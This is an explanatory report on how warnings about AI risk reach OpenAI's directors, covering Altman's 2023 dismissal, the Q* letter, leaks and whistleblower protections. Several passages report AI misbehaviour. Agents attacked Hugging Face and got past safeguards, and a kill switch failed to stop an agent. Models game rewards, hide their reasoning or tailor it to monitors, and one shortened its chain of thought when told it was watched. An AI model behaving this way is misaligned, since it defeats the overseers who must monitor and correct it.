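Sutskever sent the memo about Altman only to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley. He testified that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever used a form of disappearing email because he worried that the memos would leak. One of the directors who received them later recalled that Sutskever was "terrified". Sutskever thought Murati had probably seen the final version of the Altman memo, though he did not definitely remember this, and testified that he had shown it to nobody else at OpenAI before sending it.

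Directors who receive a disappearing message may be unable to show a colleague, a lawyer or an investor what persuaded them. In this case, lawyers still had copies, and Musk's legal team questioned Sutskever about the Altman memo, as Exhibit 19, nearly two years later.

Toner testified at the trial that Murati and Sutskever had provided the documentation behind the board's decision, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, a machine-generated summary of a report by The Verge. Toner and McCauley already distrusted Altman and took the memo as confirmation.

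### What Murati and Altman said

Murati supplied most of the memo's evidence, and she had also complained about Altman. According to thezvi's summary of Hagey, Murati told directors that Brockman, who reported to her, went over her head to Altman whenever they disagreed. According to the same summary, Altman brought the head of human resources to his one-to-one meetings with Murati until she said she would not share her feedback with the board. If that is accurate, Altman pressured one of his most senior colleagues not to talk to the directors who supervised him.

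Murati says the board asked for feedback and she told it what she was seeing. She stands by the accuracy of everything she shared. She testified at trial that Altman had undermined her and had sometimes deceived her and others. Khaleej Times reported that her concern was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She was describing a problem of management and trust, and did not mention a model she considered dangerous.

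She also testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive. After the directors dismissed him, she pressed them for a fuller justification because she feared the company would fall apart. Sutskever and Murati had largely the same evidence but reached opposite conclusions about what the board should do.

Hagey's reporting, as thezvi relays it, suggests that the directors kept quiet about their reasons for firing Altman largely to protect Murati as a source. Thezvi points out that this cannot explain why they did not give the reasons to Murati herself, whom they had just asked to serve as interim chief executive. She later signed the employees' letter that demanded Altman's return.

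Altman also testified. When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked him whether he was an honest person, he replied, "I believe so," then changed his answer to yes. Asked about the statements of Murati and other former colleagues, he repeatedly said he had not seen their testimony, according to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*. He acknowledged that people had called him deceptive ("I have heard people say that") but did not agree with them.

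Altman's defenders can also point out that many of the incidents look ordinary one at a time. Toner herself said that he could always find an innocuous-sounding explanation for any single case (Fortune, 2024). But after years of such explanations, she said, the four directors who dismissed him had concluded that they could not believe what he told them.

### The WilmerHale review

Fortune (2023) reported that within days of Altman's dismissal, OpenAI told employees that the reason was a breakdown in communications between him and the board, not "malfeasance or anything related to our financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices."

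The departing directors had asked for an independent investigation of their allegations as a condition of leaving, and OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it. In March 2024 the company published a summary that attributed Altman's dismissal to a loss of trust and ruled out several other causes, including concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products, the speed of its work, its finances and its statements to investors or customers. Fortune (2024) noted that the summary did not explain how the trust had broken down. Bret Taylor, the board's new chair, said the directors had unanimously concluded that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders for the company, and Altman rejoined the board.

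The review is weaker evidence than it might appear, because no written report exists. People involved say that WilmerHale gave its findings orally to Taylor and Lawrence Summers, the two directors who joined after the dismissal and oversaw the inquiry. Taylor responds that the oral briefings made a formal written report unnecessary. McCauley said in her deposition that when the board had earlier considered Taylor for a seat, she worried he would be too deferential to Altman.

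Several people close to the inquiry have also criticised how it worked. One employee said the investigators cared only about the events around the dismissal, not Altman's longer record, and others said they had held back because they did not trust the anonymity arrangements. Some of the lawyers involved call the inquiry independent, careful and comprehensive, and Taylor calls it thorough and independent.

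Later directors could lack the information their predecessors had acted on. Altman has said he believes everyone who joined the board after his return received the oral briefings. A person with direct knowledge calls that a lie. Without a written report, a new director who wanted to know what WilmerHale thought of the India test or the advice on GPT-4 Turbo would have to rely on the memories of people who heard the briefings.

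### What the verdict decided

Musk's case ended on 18 May 2026 without a ruling on any of this. A nine-person jury unanimously found that he had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed his claims, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, and The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* points out that the jury did not find that OpenAI had acted lawfully.

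The jury's finding concerned when Musk learned of the conduct he was suing over. The jurors took only about 90 minutes to decide that he had known as early as 2021. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reported that the judge said there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding". OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, said the result confirmed that the suit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Musk, who owns a rival AI company, said he would appeal.

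The jurors did not have to decide whether Murati or Altman was telling the truth about the lawyer's advice, or whether Toner was right about ChatGPT. Even a verdict on the merits might not have settled those questions, because Musk's claims were about OpenAI's charitable purpose and its leaders' enrichment. Some allegations were made under oath at the trial, which gives them more weight than an anonymous interview, but the trial did not establish that they were true.

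### How little the directors heard about the models

Very little of what insiders told the directors was about dangerous capabilities. The DSB episodes come closest, because the DSB existed to judge whether a release was risky. But the directors learned that a review had not taken place, or that Altman had misdescribed one. Nobody is known to have told them what a review of the India model or GPT-4 Turbo would have found. The main possible example of a warning about a capability is a letter that researchers reportedly sent to the board about an advance called Q*.

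Toner also told the Wall Street Journal in December 2023 that the dismissal was not about AI safety, according to Fortune (2023). Her account matches the company's statement and WilmerHale's summary, although she and OpenAI's leadership agree on little else about the affair. Insiders may still have been concerned about safety. Sutskever told another director that he did not think Altman should "have his finger on the button", meaning control over AI at least as intelligent as humans. His worry was about who would control a future system, and his memo is not known to have addressed whether an existing model could break into a network or help someone make a weapon.

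Nathan Labenz, an outsider, came closer to telling the board about a model. He tested GPT-4 before its release as a red-teamer, someone who tries to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses. He later wrote that the board had not known about the model's jailbreaks, which are ways of bypassing its safeguards, and had not even tried GPT-4 before its early release. If he was right, the directors lacked basic information about the most capable model their company had built, and none of the executives or employees who contacted them in 2023 is known to have supplied it.

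The information the directors did receive was still indirectly relevant to the danger of future models. Toner alleges that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes on several occasions, which made it "basically impossible" to know how well those processes worked. Once the directors had reason to doubt his descriptions, they would have needed to see the DSB's records and evaluation results for themselves. Toner is known to have done so for the three features of GPT-4. For GPT-4 Turbo, the directors had Sutskever's memo, but Sutskever did not know whether a review had taken place.

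## Leaks to the press and public warnings

On 22 November 2023, the day after OpenAI agreed to take Altman back, Reuters reported that several of the company's researchers had written to the board before his dismissal. They had warned about an algorithm called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), a discovery they said could threaten humanity. If the story is right, the letter is the only known case from 2023 of OpenAI staff warning the directors about what a model could do.

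### The Q* letter

The final version of Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) relied on two unnamed sources. The reporters had not seen the letter, and the researchers who wrote it did not respond to requests for comment. The sources did not specify which dangers the letter described. They called it one factor in a longer list of grievances, which also included worries about selling new technology before understanding its consequences.

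One source said that Q*, given vast computing resources, could solve certain maths problems at the level of grade-school students. The researchers were excited about what might follow. Language models of the time wrote by predicting the next word and could answer the same question differently each time. A maths problem has one right answer, so a model that solved such problems reliably might go on to reason about science. As the sources described it, the letter was largely a forecast about a line of research. A director could have asked for the maths results, but they would not have been enough to tell whether the method was dangerous.

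Reuters soon toned down its account of the letter's importance. An early version of its story described the letter and the algorithm as "a catalyst that caused the board to oust Altman". A later version, *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (Tong, Dastin and Hu, 2023), changed this to "a key development ahead of the board's ouster", and the final text is similar. In the later wording, Reuters says only that the letter came before the dismissal.

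The account of Mira Murati's message to staff changed as well. In the early version, one source said she had told employees that the letter "precipitated the board's actions". In the final version, the source said the message acknowledged a project called Q* and a letter to the board. An OpenAI spokesperson said Murati had only alerted staff to certain media stories, without commenting on whether they were accurate. An employee could easily have read such a message as confirmation. Nobody outside the company can tell who was right without the text of the message.

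The same evening, The Verge published a denial from one unnamed person, who said that the directors had received no such letter and that research progress played no part in the dismissal. The article, *A recent OpenAI breakthrough on the path to AGI* (2023), also quotes the company's spokesperson, Lindsey Held Bolton, but she denied only that Murati had confirmed the story, so the only outright denial of the letter, like the claim itself, came from an anonymous source.

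Hetzner reported that Helen Toner, in her 2024 podcast interview, attributed Altman's dismissal to his dishonesty and disputed the idea that a technical advance had frightened the directors. She has an interest in how people judge the decision, but little apparent reason to hide a fear of dangerous technology, which would have been at least as respectable a motive. The blogger thezvi, summarising Keach Hagey's reporting, also concludes that the dismissal was not about existential risk.

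Q* was a real project. Two people who knew about it told The Atlantic that OpenAI had applied the algorithm to maths problems, though they doubted it was a breakthrough worth fearing. The day before his dismissal, Altman had told a summit in San Francisco that he had recently been present for a major advance. BGR's *Did Sam Altman Just Confirm OpenAI's Q* AI Breakthrough?* found no definitive answer on whether he meant Q*. Reuters reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had renamed the project Strawberry, and press reports said that o1, a model released that September, came out of the project. OpenAI trained o1 to write out its reasoning before answering. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, this technique let models solve problems they previously could not and changed the course of AI. The researchers who were optimistic about Q* seem to have been right about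 the method, regardless of their views on its dangers.

Q*'s existence is therefore well established, but it is unproven that anyone sent the board a letter about it. There is little reason to believe that such a letter caused Altman's dismissal, since a director who voted to dismiss him says it didn't, and even Reuters' sources listed other grievances. The sources may have heard about a different document, though this is only a guess. Jan Leike had emailed some directors about the company's priorities, and Sutskever had sent three directors his memo about Altman, so a rumour that "a researcher wrote to the board" would have been true even if nobody had written about Q*.

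### How a story reaches the directors

A leak to a journalist usually reaches the executives before the directors, who then have to request the emails or test results behind the story. Publication gives the directors a reason to request them, because shareholders, customers and members of Congress can all question the company, and a director may want to know the answers beforehand.

It is difficult to establish whether a director learned anything from a particular leak. AI companies do not publish the minutes of their board meetings, and a director who first learns of something alarming from a newspaper has little reason to say so. If the company changes course soon afterwards, it may have planned to do so anyway.

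### Two reports on OpenAI's security

In July 2024, the New York Times reported that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023. *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), the Times story as republished by The Star in Malaysia, says that he took details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. He did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told employees about the breach at a meeting in April 2023. They did not tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and they did not tell the FBI because they believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

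Accounts differ on whether executives told the board about the breach. The Star's text mentions only the staff meeting. Silicon UK's *Hacker Stole OpenAI Internal Documents* and Digital Trends' *OpenAI never disclosed that hackers cracked its internal messaging system* both say the Times reported that executives told the directors too. The Times may have included that detail in only some editions. A memo sent to the directors after the breach also makes it likely that they knew something about it. In the memo, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who managed technical programmes at OpenAI intended to keep future AI from causing serious harm, wrote that the company was doing too little to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets.

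The people who were directors in April 2023 had thus probably known about the breach for 15 months when the public found out. Most of them had left the board by then. Of the four who dismissed Altman, only Adam D'Angelo remained, and the newer directors could have first learned of the breach from the Times. One of them, Paul Nakasone, had run the National Security Agency and would have understood better than most what such a theft meant. No director is known to have said that the story was new to them.

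Directors could have learned more from the Times story of 29 September 2026, in which Frenkel and colleagues went beyond the two employees' emails about weak monitoring. Staff had raised such concerns for months, according to two employees, and had also asked about weaknesses in the software the company used to manage day-to-day safety. The two said management brushed the questions aside or acted on them too slowly. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company took any security report seriously and had internal channels for reporting safety issues.

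Outsiders told the reporters much the same. In July, researchers at the security company Hacktron used one of Anthropic's models to find a way into OpenAI's systems. One said this route could have given him full access to employees' Slack conversations. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote to them that it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths, and later apologised. OpenAI paid them $6,500.

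By late September the directors knew that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. No public evidence shows whether they also knew that two employees had warned executives about the monitoring beforehand, or how the executives had answered. Because the story described particular emails, any director who read it could have asked for them by sender, subject and approximate date. That is an advantage over the Q* story, which described a letter its reporters had not seen.

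OpenAI's most visible change of plans came the day before the Times published its article, when the company announced that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Frenkel and colleagues attribute the decision to security concerns that OpenAI's own researchers had raised. In that case, at least, someone with authority appears to have acted on an internal report rather than on the article.

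The story put public pressure on the board. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, published the same day, Marcus (2026) called for new management at OpenAI. He expected the directors not to act, and argued that they should be liable if they didn't. He also predicted that anyone who sued OpenAI over its agents would use the headline as evidence. After a story this prominent, a director would find it hard to claim ignorance of the warnings.

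### A design that makes reasoning harder to read

On 1 September 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI had built its next model, GPT-6 Astra, partly with a technique that leaves less of the model's reasoning in writing. This leak concerned the model's design, unlike the leaks about security.

Since o1, models have written out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. People and automated monitors can read this text for signs that a model is planning something harmful. It may not fully match what the model computes, but it is one of the few tools companies have. Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, led an outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that a lack of these transcripts would have greatly hampered the investigation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad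 humana para vigilar* (2026). If the transcripts get worse, staff will know less about what their models are doing and have less to report to anyone, including the board.

A language model usually passes information through its many layers of computation once, from first to last, and then writes a token, which is a word or part of one. With recurrent depth, which critics call opaque recurrence, the model sends information from a later layer back to an earlier one, so it uses some layers more than once before it writes a token. This extra computation is not written out as text. Understanding AI explains that a model with 100 layers might in this way reason nearly as well as one with 200, while needing less memory.

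OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called The Information's report confused and said that chain-of-thought monitoring was a central goal of the company's research. Later that week, OpenAI launched Astra and wrote in its system card that the model "shows a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". In one of the company's evaluations, the model shortened its chain of thought after testers told it they were monitoring it. In an outside test, Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without writing any steps were 8.6 times those of the next best model. If the other model succeeded half the time, Astra would succeed about 90% of the time (8.6 / 9.6).

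Pachocki replied that the computation behind each token in Astra is at most about twice as deep as in GPT-4, a much older model. Critics worry more about later models. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, said he did not know whether Astra was much harder to monitor, but that OpenAI could now increase the recurrence massively and destroy this kind of monitoring, according to Infobae's *Por qué Astra, la nueva IA de OpenAi, preocupa a expertos* (2026).

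The leak could have informed OpenAI's directors at most a few days before the company published the information itself. The Safety and Security Committee supervises safety evaluations, so its members may have seen the figures before The Information reported them, though OpenAI has not said so. The public reaction may have been more useful to the directors than the leak. While a system card describes one model, Shlegeris had identified a decision that a board could make about future models, which was whether to limit how much recurrence the company may use.

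The story may also have been news to directors at other companies. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI навчила Astra думати інакше*, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were already discussing similar approaches. Anthropic's directors could have asked their own management about this on 2 September, even if no one at Anthropic had leaked anything.

### Fears about models the public has not seen

On 24 November 2026, the news site Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic employees feared their companies' unreleased models were too powerful to release safely. It cited more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions. Some thought researchers could solve the problems, while others wanted to stop training new models, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*.

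The sources had two main technical worries. One was reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for passing tests. A capable model can earn the reward without doing what its developers intended, for example by getting around a safety restriction. The other was that the most advanced internal models increasingly concealed their reasoning or gave explanations meant to satisfy the people monitoring them. One researcher said that if companies keep making models smarter than people, the models "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Many of the sources also called executives "out of touch" with safety (Farrell, 2026, *Staff at Anthropic and Open AI sound alarm on advanced models*).

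A director who followed the news would have known about the technical problems before Axios wrote about them. OpenAI had disclosed on 18 November that it had paused the training of some systems and delayed GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety standards, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. In September, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam had said that models were getting better at detecting when someone was watching them, which makes their real behaviour harder to test.

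The extent of the disagreement among staff could still have been new to directors. An executive might describe the same risks accurately in a briefing but leave out that some of the researchers working on them want training to stop. But the number of sources is a poor guide to how common that view is. If the two companies employed 10,000 people between them, two dozen sources would be about one in 400, and the people most likely to talk to a reporter are those who disagree with management. Sources familiar with internal discussions may also not be current employees. A director could ask for an anonymous survey of the research staff to learn how common the view is.

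OpenAI's spokesperson told Axios that the company's new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that the company might hold back releases "even when it costs us". Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reported that Anthropic had also delayed the initial training of a recent model to strengthen security. Neither company is known to have said whether its directors had heard the employees' concerns.

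Politicians reacted within a day or two. Representative Greg Casar said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to delay action until the following year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. A congressional hearing could give directors sworn testimony from their own staff, but Casar and Schatz had only called for action.

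Anthropic had listed its shares five days earlier, so its directors also had new shareholders to think about. The shares first fell below their offer price in early trading on the day Axios published, though that may be a coincidence.

### Warnings that reveal no secret

Employees can also warn the public without leaking anything. Jacob Coxon, who said he had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on 8 September 2026 that he was resigning from Anthropic. He wrote on X that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that some people developing AI believed it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC11. Neither company immediately responded.

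The parts of Coxon's posts that the Associated Press quoted do not identify a model, test or decision that a director could look up. Anthropic's directors could learn from them that one of the company's researchers had left because he considered its pace reckless. To learn more, they would have had to ask Coxon what he had seen and whether he had told his managers.

Some people speak openly without resigning. In September, Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science (research on making models act as people intend), wrote on social media that there was a nonzero chance of AI destroying humanity within the next decade. Dario Amodei later published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026). Hubinger and Coxon did not necessarily persuade him, since he had been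 worried about such risks for years.

David Robinson's warning was more useful to a board. He left OpenAI after three and a half years and published the essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" in The Atlantic in October 2026. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* reported that he had helped draft the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. Few people are likely to have known more about the safety information that OpenAI prepared for others.

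Robinson's main objection was to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards when problems appear. In an NPR interview, published by WBOI as *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he said this had worked well for chatbots but was no longer enough for agents that act in the world. He compared AI companies with airlines, where a tired mechanic can tick the wrong box without causing a crash because other checks will catch the mistake. He thought AI companies lacked such back-ups. He also said the loss of control he feared most was probably still some way off.

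OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. Both accounts could be accurate. OpenAI did pause training in September, but after an agent had got past its safeguards, which is the pattern Robinson criticised.

Directors could check parts of his case. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he cited a recent incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent. A board can ask to see the records of that failure. It can also ask to speak with him. He could decline, but he has just given a national radio interview on the subject, so he would probably agree. He felt he should have stayed and fought for change, but found it next to impossible at the speed the company was moving. He does not seem to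 have said publicly whether he ever took his concerns to a director, and the board would benefit from asking him.

The website frominside.ai presents testimonies, which could help a director see whether several people describe the same problem. As with Coxon and Robinson, the testimonies' value to a board depends on whether the writers witnessed what they describe and name something the board can check.

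### What leaks cost

Leaked information can reach people who will misuse it. The September 2026 Times story carried this risk because it described security flaws at OpenAI, although the company had fixed one of them, a bug that exposed users' ChatGPT logs, before publication. Employees also told the reporters that hackers were still warning the company about open vulnerabilities. Attackers could conclude from this that OpenAI's systems were worth probing, but the article did not reveal where the vulnerabilities were.

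A leak about a risky technique can also draw competitors' attention to it. The Information reported that OpenAI was using recurrence in its flagship model. The people most worried about the technique do not want other companies to copy it, and Zvi Mowshowitz feared a race to the bottom that only regulation might prevent. The story probably did little damage, because Anthropic and Google DeepMind reportedly already knew of similar designs and OpenAI was about to release the model.

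Readers of a leak see only what the source and the journalist select. Frenkel and colleagues saw the exchange between the employees and the executives, but their article paraphrases the reply. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the executives gave any reason other than the schedule, such as a monitoring plan they thought was adequate. A director could find out by asking for the whole exchange.

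Stories also change as other outlets retell them. *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough* (Hetzner, 2023) at one point describes the Q* letter as "sent by the board", which reverses who warned whom. Infobae reports that Pachocki called the news about Astra potentially the worst development yet for AI safety, and then that he dismissed the report as confused. The first remark almost certainly came from a critic. A director who relies on a garbled summary may ask management the wrong question and get a truthful denial. Similarly, Bolton's statement about Murati's message did not deny that the letter existed, yet The Verge presented the statement as refuting the story.

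Outsiders can check very little of what anonymous sources say about unreleased models, as Inc. Russia pointed out about the Axios report. Directors can check more because they can demand the logs, but they need to know which logs to ask for. A source who gives a journalist the name of a model and the date of a test helps directors find the right logs, but also makes it much easier for the company to work out who talked.

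Companies may respond to leaks by limiting who can see sensitive results. There is no public evidence of how far OpenAI has done this. In October 2026 it dismissed three safety researchers for what it called mishandling sensitive information, and they denied rumours that they had been The Information's source. Whether or not they leaked anything, the dismissals give their colleagues a reason to share less with one another and with outside evaluators.

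Suppose 40 people at a company know about a worrying test result, and each independently has a 5% chance of telling a director. The chance that at least one of them does is about 87% (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). If the company reacts to a leak by restricting such results to five people, the chance falls to about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵). Such a restriction would also have left less for the 2023 hacker to steal, since he found his material in a forum where employees discussed their work.

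## What employees risk by reporting

An employee who tells a director about a worrying test result could lose her job and part of her pay. The company could also sue her, and other AI companies might not want to hire her. She may risk more by telling a journalist.

### Jobs, shares, lawsuits and careers

Most American employees work "at will", which means that their employer can dismiss them at any time without giving a reason, unless the real reason is illegal. A company that dismisses someone soon after she raised a concern may have an unrelated reason, but it would also claim to have one if it were punishing her. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”* that the company says she discriminated against a male employee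 and that she denies it, and the timing of her dismissal is consistent with both accounts.

AI companies pay their staff partly in shares that "vest", or become the employee's to keep, gradually. Suppose a researcher receives a grant of $4 million in shares over four years. If the company dismisses her after two years, she normally keeps the half that has vested and loses the other $2 million. While the company is private, she can usually sell her vested shares only when it arranges a sale.

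Employees also sign confidentiality agreements. A company can sue someone who breaks one or takes its trade secrets. In 2025, xAI sued a former engineer for allegedly taking secrets to OpenAI. Showing test logs to a director of the company is much less likely to lead to a lawsuit than showing them to a reporter. No leading AI company is publicly known to have sued an employee for warning about a model's dangers, but the possibility may keep people quiet, because defending a lawsuit is expensive even for someone who wins.

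The damage to a career is harder to measure. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and their researchers tend to know one another. If one company says that a researcher mishandled sensitive information, the others will hear about it and may hesitate to hire her because they also have secrets to protect. Outside safety organisations may hesitate too, since many depend on the same companies for access to models. A researcher on an H-1B work visa generally has at most 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change her immigration status or leave the United States.

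### OpenAI's exit agreements until May 2024

Until May 2024, OpenAI could also threaten departing employees' vested equity, the shares they had already earned. Vox reporter Kelsey Piper revealed the practice that month. When employees left, OpenAI asked them to sign an exit agreement with a non-disparagement clause, in which they promised never to criticise the company or tell anyone that the clause existed. The documents governing their shares allowed OpenAI to cancel vested equity if they refused to sign. They could also lose it if they signed and later criticised the company.

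The researcher with $2 million in vested shares therefore had to choose between the money and the right to criticise OpenAI. The documents also let the company exclude former employees from share sales, so even those who kept their shares might be unable to sell them.

The agreements could also affect what directors heard. Someone who has just left knows what happened inside and no longer has a job to lose, so she should be one of a board's most candid sources. A private letter to a director might not have counted as disparagement, but few people would risk $2 million by sending one. Because the agreements were secret, a director who heard little criticism from former staff could easily have assumed that they had none.

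Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 and refused to sign the company's exit agreement. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks. He said he gave up his equity so that he could criticise the company later. He estimated that the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth, and the New York Times put its value at about $1.7 million.

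Kokotajlo later told Fortune (2024) that employees also faced pressure while they worked at OpenAI. He described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said the communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine.

The day after Vox's first article, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to cancel equity. His signature shows that he approved the documents, though he may not have read or remembered the provision.

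On 23 May, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed. It released them from their non-disparagement agreements and removed the clause from its standard exit papers. Kokotajlo, who had been prepared to lose his shares, could now keep them. In June the company also said that former employees could join share sales on the same terms as current staff.

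The release had one exception: if the company had also promised not to criticise the employee, both promises stayed in force. These mutual agreements are most likely among people who negotiated their departure. Such people are often senior, so some of the best-informed former employees may still be bound.

Ordinary confidentiality agreements also remained in force. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published a letter arguing that these agreements stopped them from voicing concerns "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". Only seven of them gave their names, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. A former employee could now call OpenAI reckless but could still be sued for describing the test result that convinced her.

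### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

On 13 July 2024, the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers at OpenAI had complained to the US financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), that the company's agreements discouraged staff from talking to the government. The whistleblowers alleged that employees needed OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and had to waive any whistleblower reward due to them. They also alleged that the non-disparagement clause made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.

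An SEC rule forbids anyone, including private companies, to impede people from reporting possible violations to the commission. The whistleblowers asked the SEC to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement and to have the company tell its staff about their right to report. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

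Members of Congress then asked OpenAI for details. In a letter, Senator Schatz's office pointed out that OpenAI required its suppliers to ban retaliation and provide reporting channels, and asked whether the company did the same for its own staff and to whom those channels reported. Warren and Trahan requested information about OpenAI's protections for whistleblowers to judge whether the federal government needed to step in. Another senator asked for records of employees' requests to disclose information and of any SEC investigations by 15 August, according to a summary by Longterm Wiki. The records of employees' requests would be especially informative because they would show whether staff had asked for permission to talk to the authorities and what the company had answered.

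Whistleblower Network News reported that Stephen Kohn, the whistleblowers' lawyer, called the senators' requests "not sufficient" to undo the agreements' effect on staff. An employee who signed one of the old agreements might keep believing she needed permission to report until someone told her otherwise.

The dispute over vested equity is largely settled because OpenAI gave up the power to cancel it, but the outcome of the complaint to the SEC is unknown. The SEC has announced no finding or penalty against OpenAI over these agreements. Because it rarely confirms investigations, it could have rejected the complaint, still be working on it or never have taken it up.

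### Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner's case involves an internal report that reached the directors. Most of the detail comes from his June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In *OpenAI #8*, thezvi summarises the interview and warns that it is only one side of the story.

Aschenbrenner says he first gave his memo about foreign theft of OpenAI's secrets to colleagues and a few senior managers, most of whom told him it was helpful. After a serious security incident some weeks later, he sent the memo to some of the directors, who pressed management about security. Within days, he says, it was clear to him that the company's leaders were unhappy that he had gone to the board, and human resources gave him an official warning for doing so.

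OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. The Information reported at the time that, after an internal investigation, the company had dismissed him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* said it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked.

Aschenbrenner says the alleged leak was a document of ideas about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to AGI. He had removed anything he considered sensitive and shared it with three outside researchers for comment, which he says was normal at the company. He says that when he asked what in it was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He also says the company told him it was firing him, rather than giving him another warning, because of the security memo.

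OpenAI told the New York Times in July 2024 that it appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised but that they did not lead to his departure. It also disagreed with how he described its security.

The two sides agree that he wrote a memo and that OpenAI later dismissed him, and he does not deny sharing the other document. They disagree about the memo's role in the dismissal. The official warning would be strong evidence if someone published it. A warning for giving company secrets to outsiders would support OpenAI's account, but a warning for writing to directors would mean the company had punished an employee for using an internal route to the people who supervise its management.

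According to people who spoke to Reuters, other employees took security concerns to the board, and some thought afterward that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. OpenAI said that it invests heavily in security. There is no public information on whether any of these employees suffered for speaking up, so Aschenbrenner's experience may or may not have been typical.

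### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the end of September 2026. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which quotes all three researchers and the company.

In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led the writing of a paper, co-authored by Wang, arguing that companies should keep models' chains of thought readable. In the summer of 2026, staff at several AI companies discussed efforts to build models that would reason longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies should avoid such designs, and Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel with about two dozen members, including the chief scientist, Jakub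 Pachocki.

By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed it with a director and a senior executive. He also says that, after OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, he gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets. If so, at least one director heard from an employee about the risk of unreadable reasoning before The Information reported on 1 September that OpenAI had used a technique with that risk in Astra.

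Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator investigating the attack on Hugging Face. He had complained internally that METR would not get enough access. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the agents' logs, and Korbak communicated with him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

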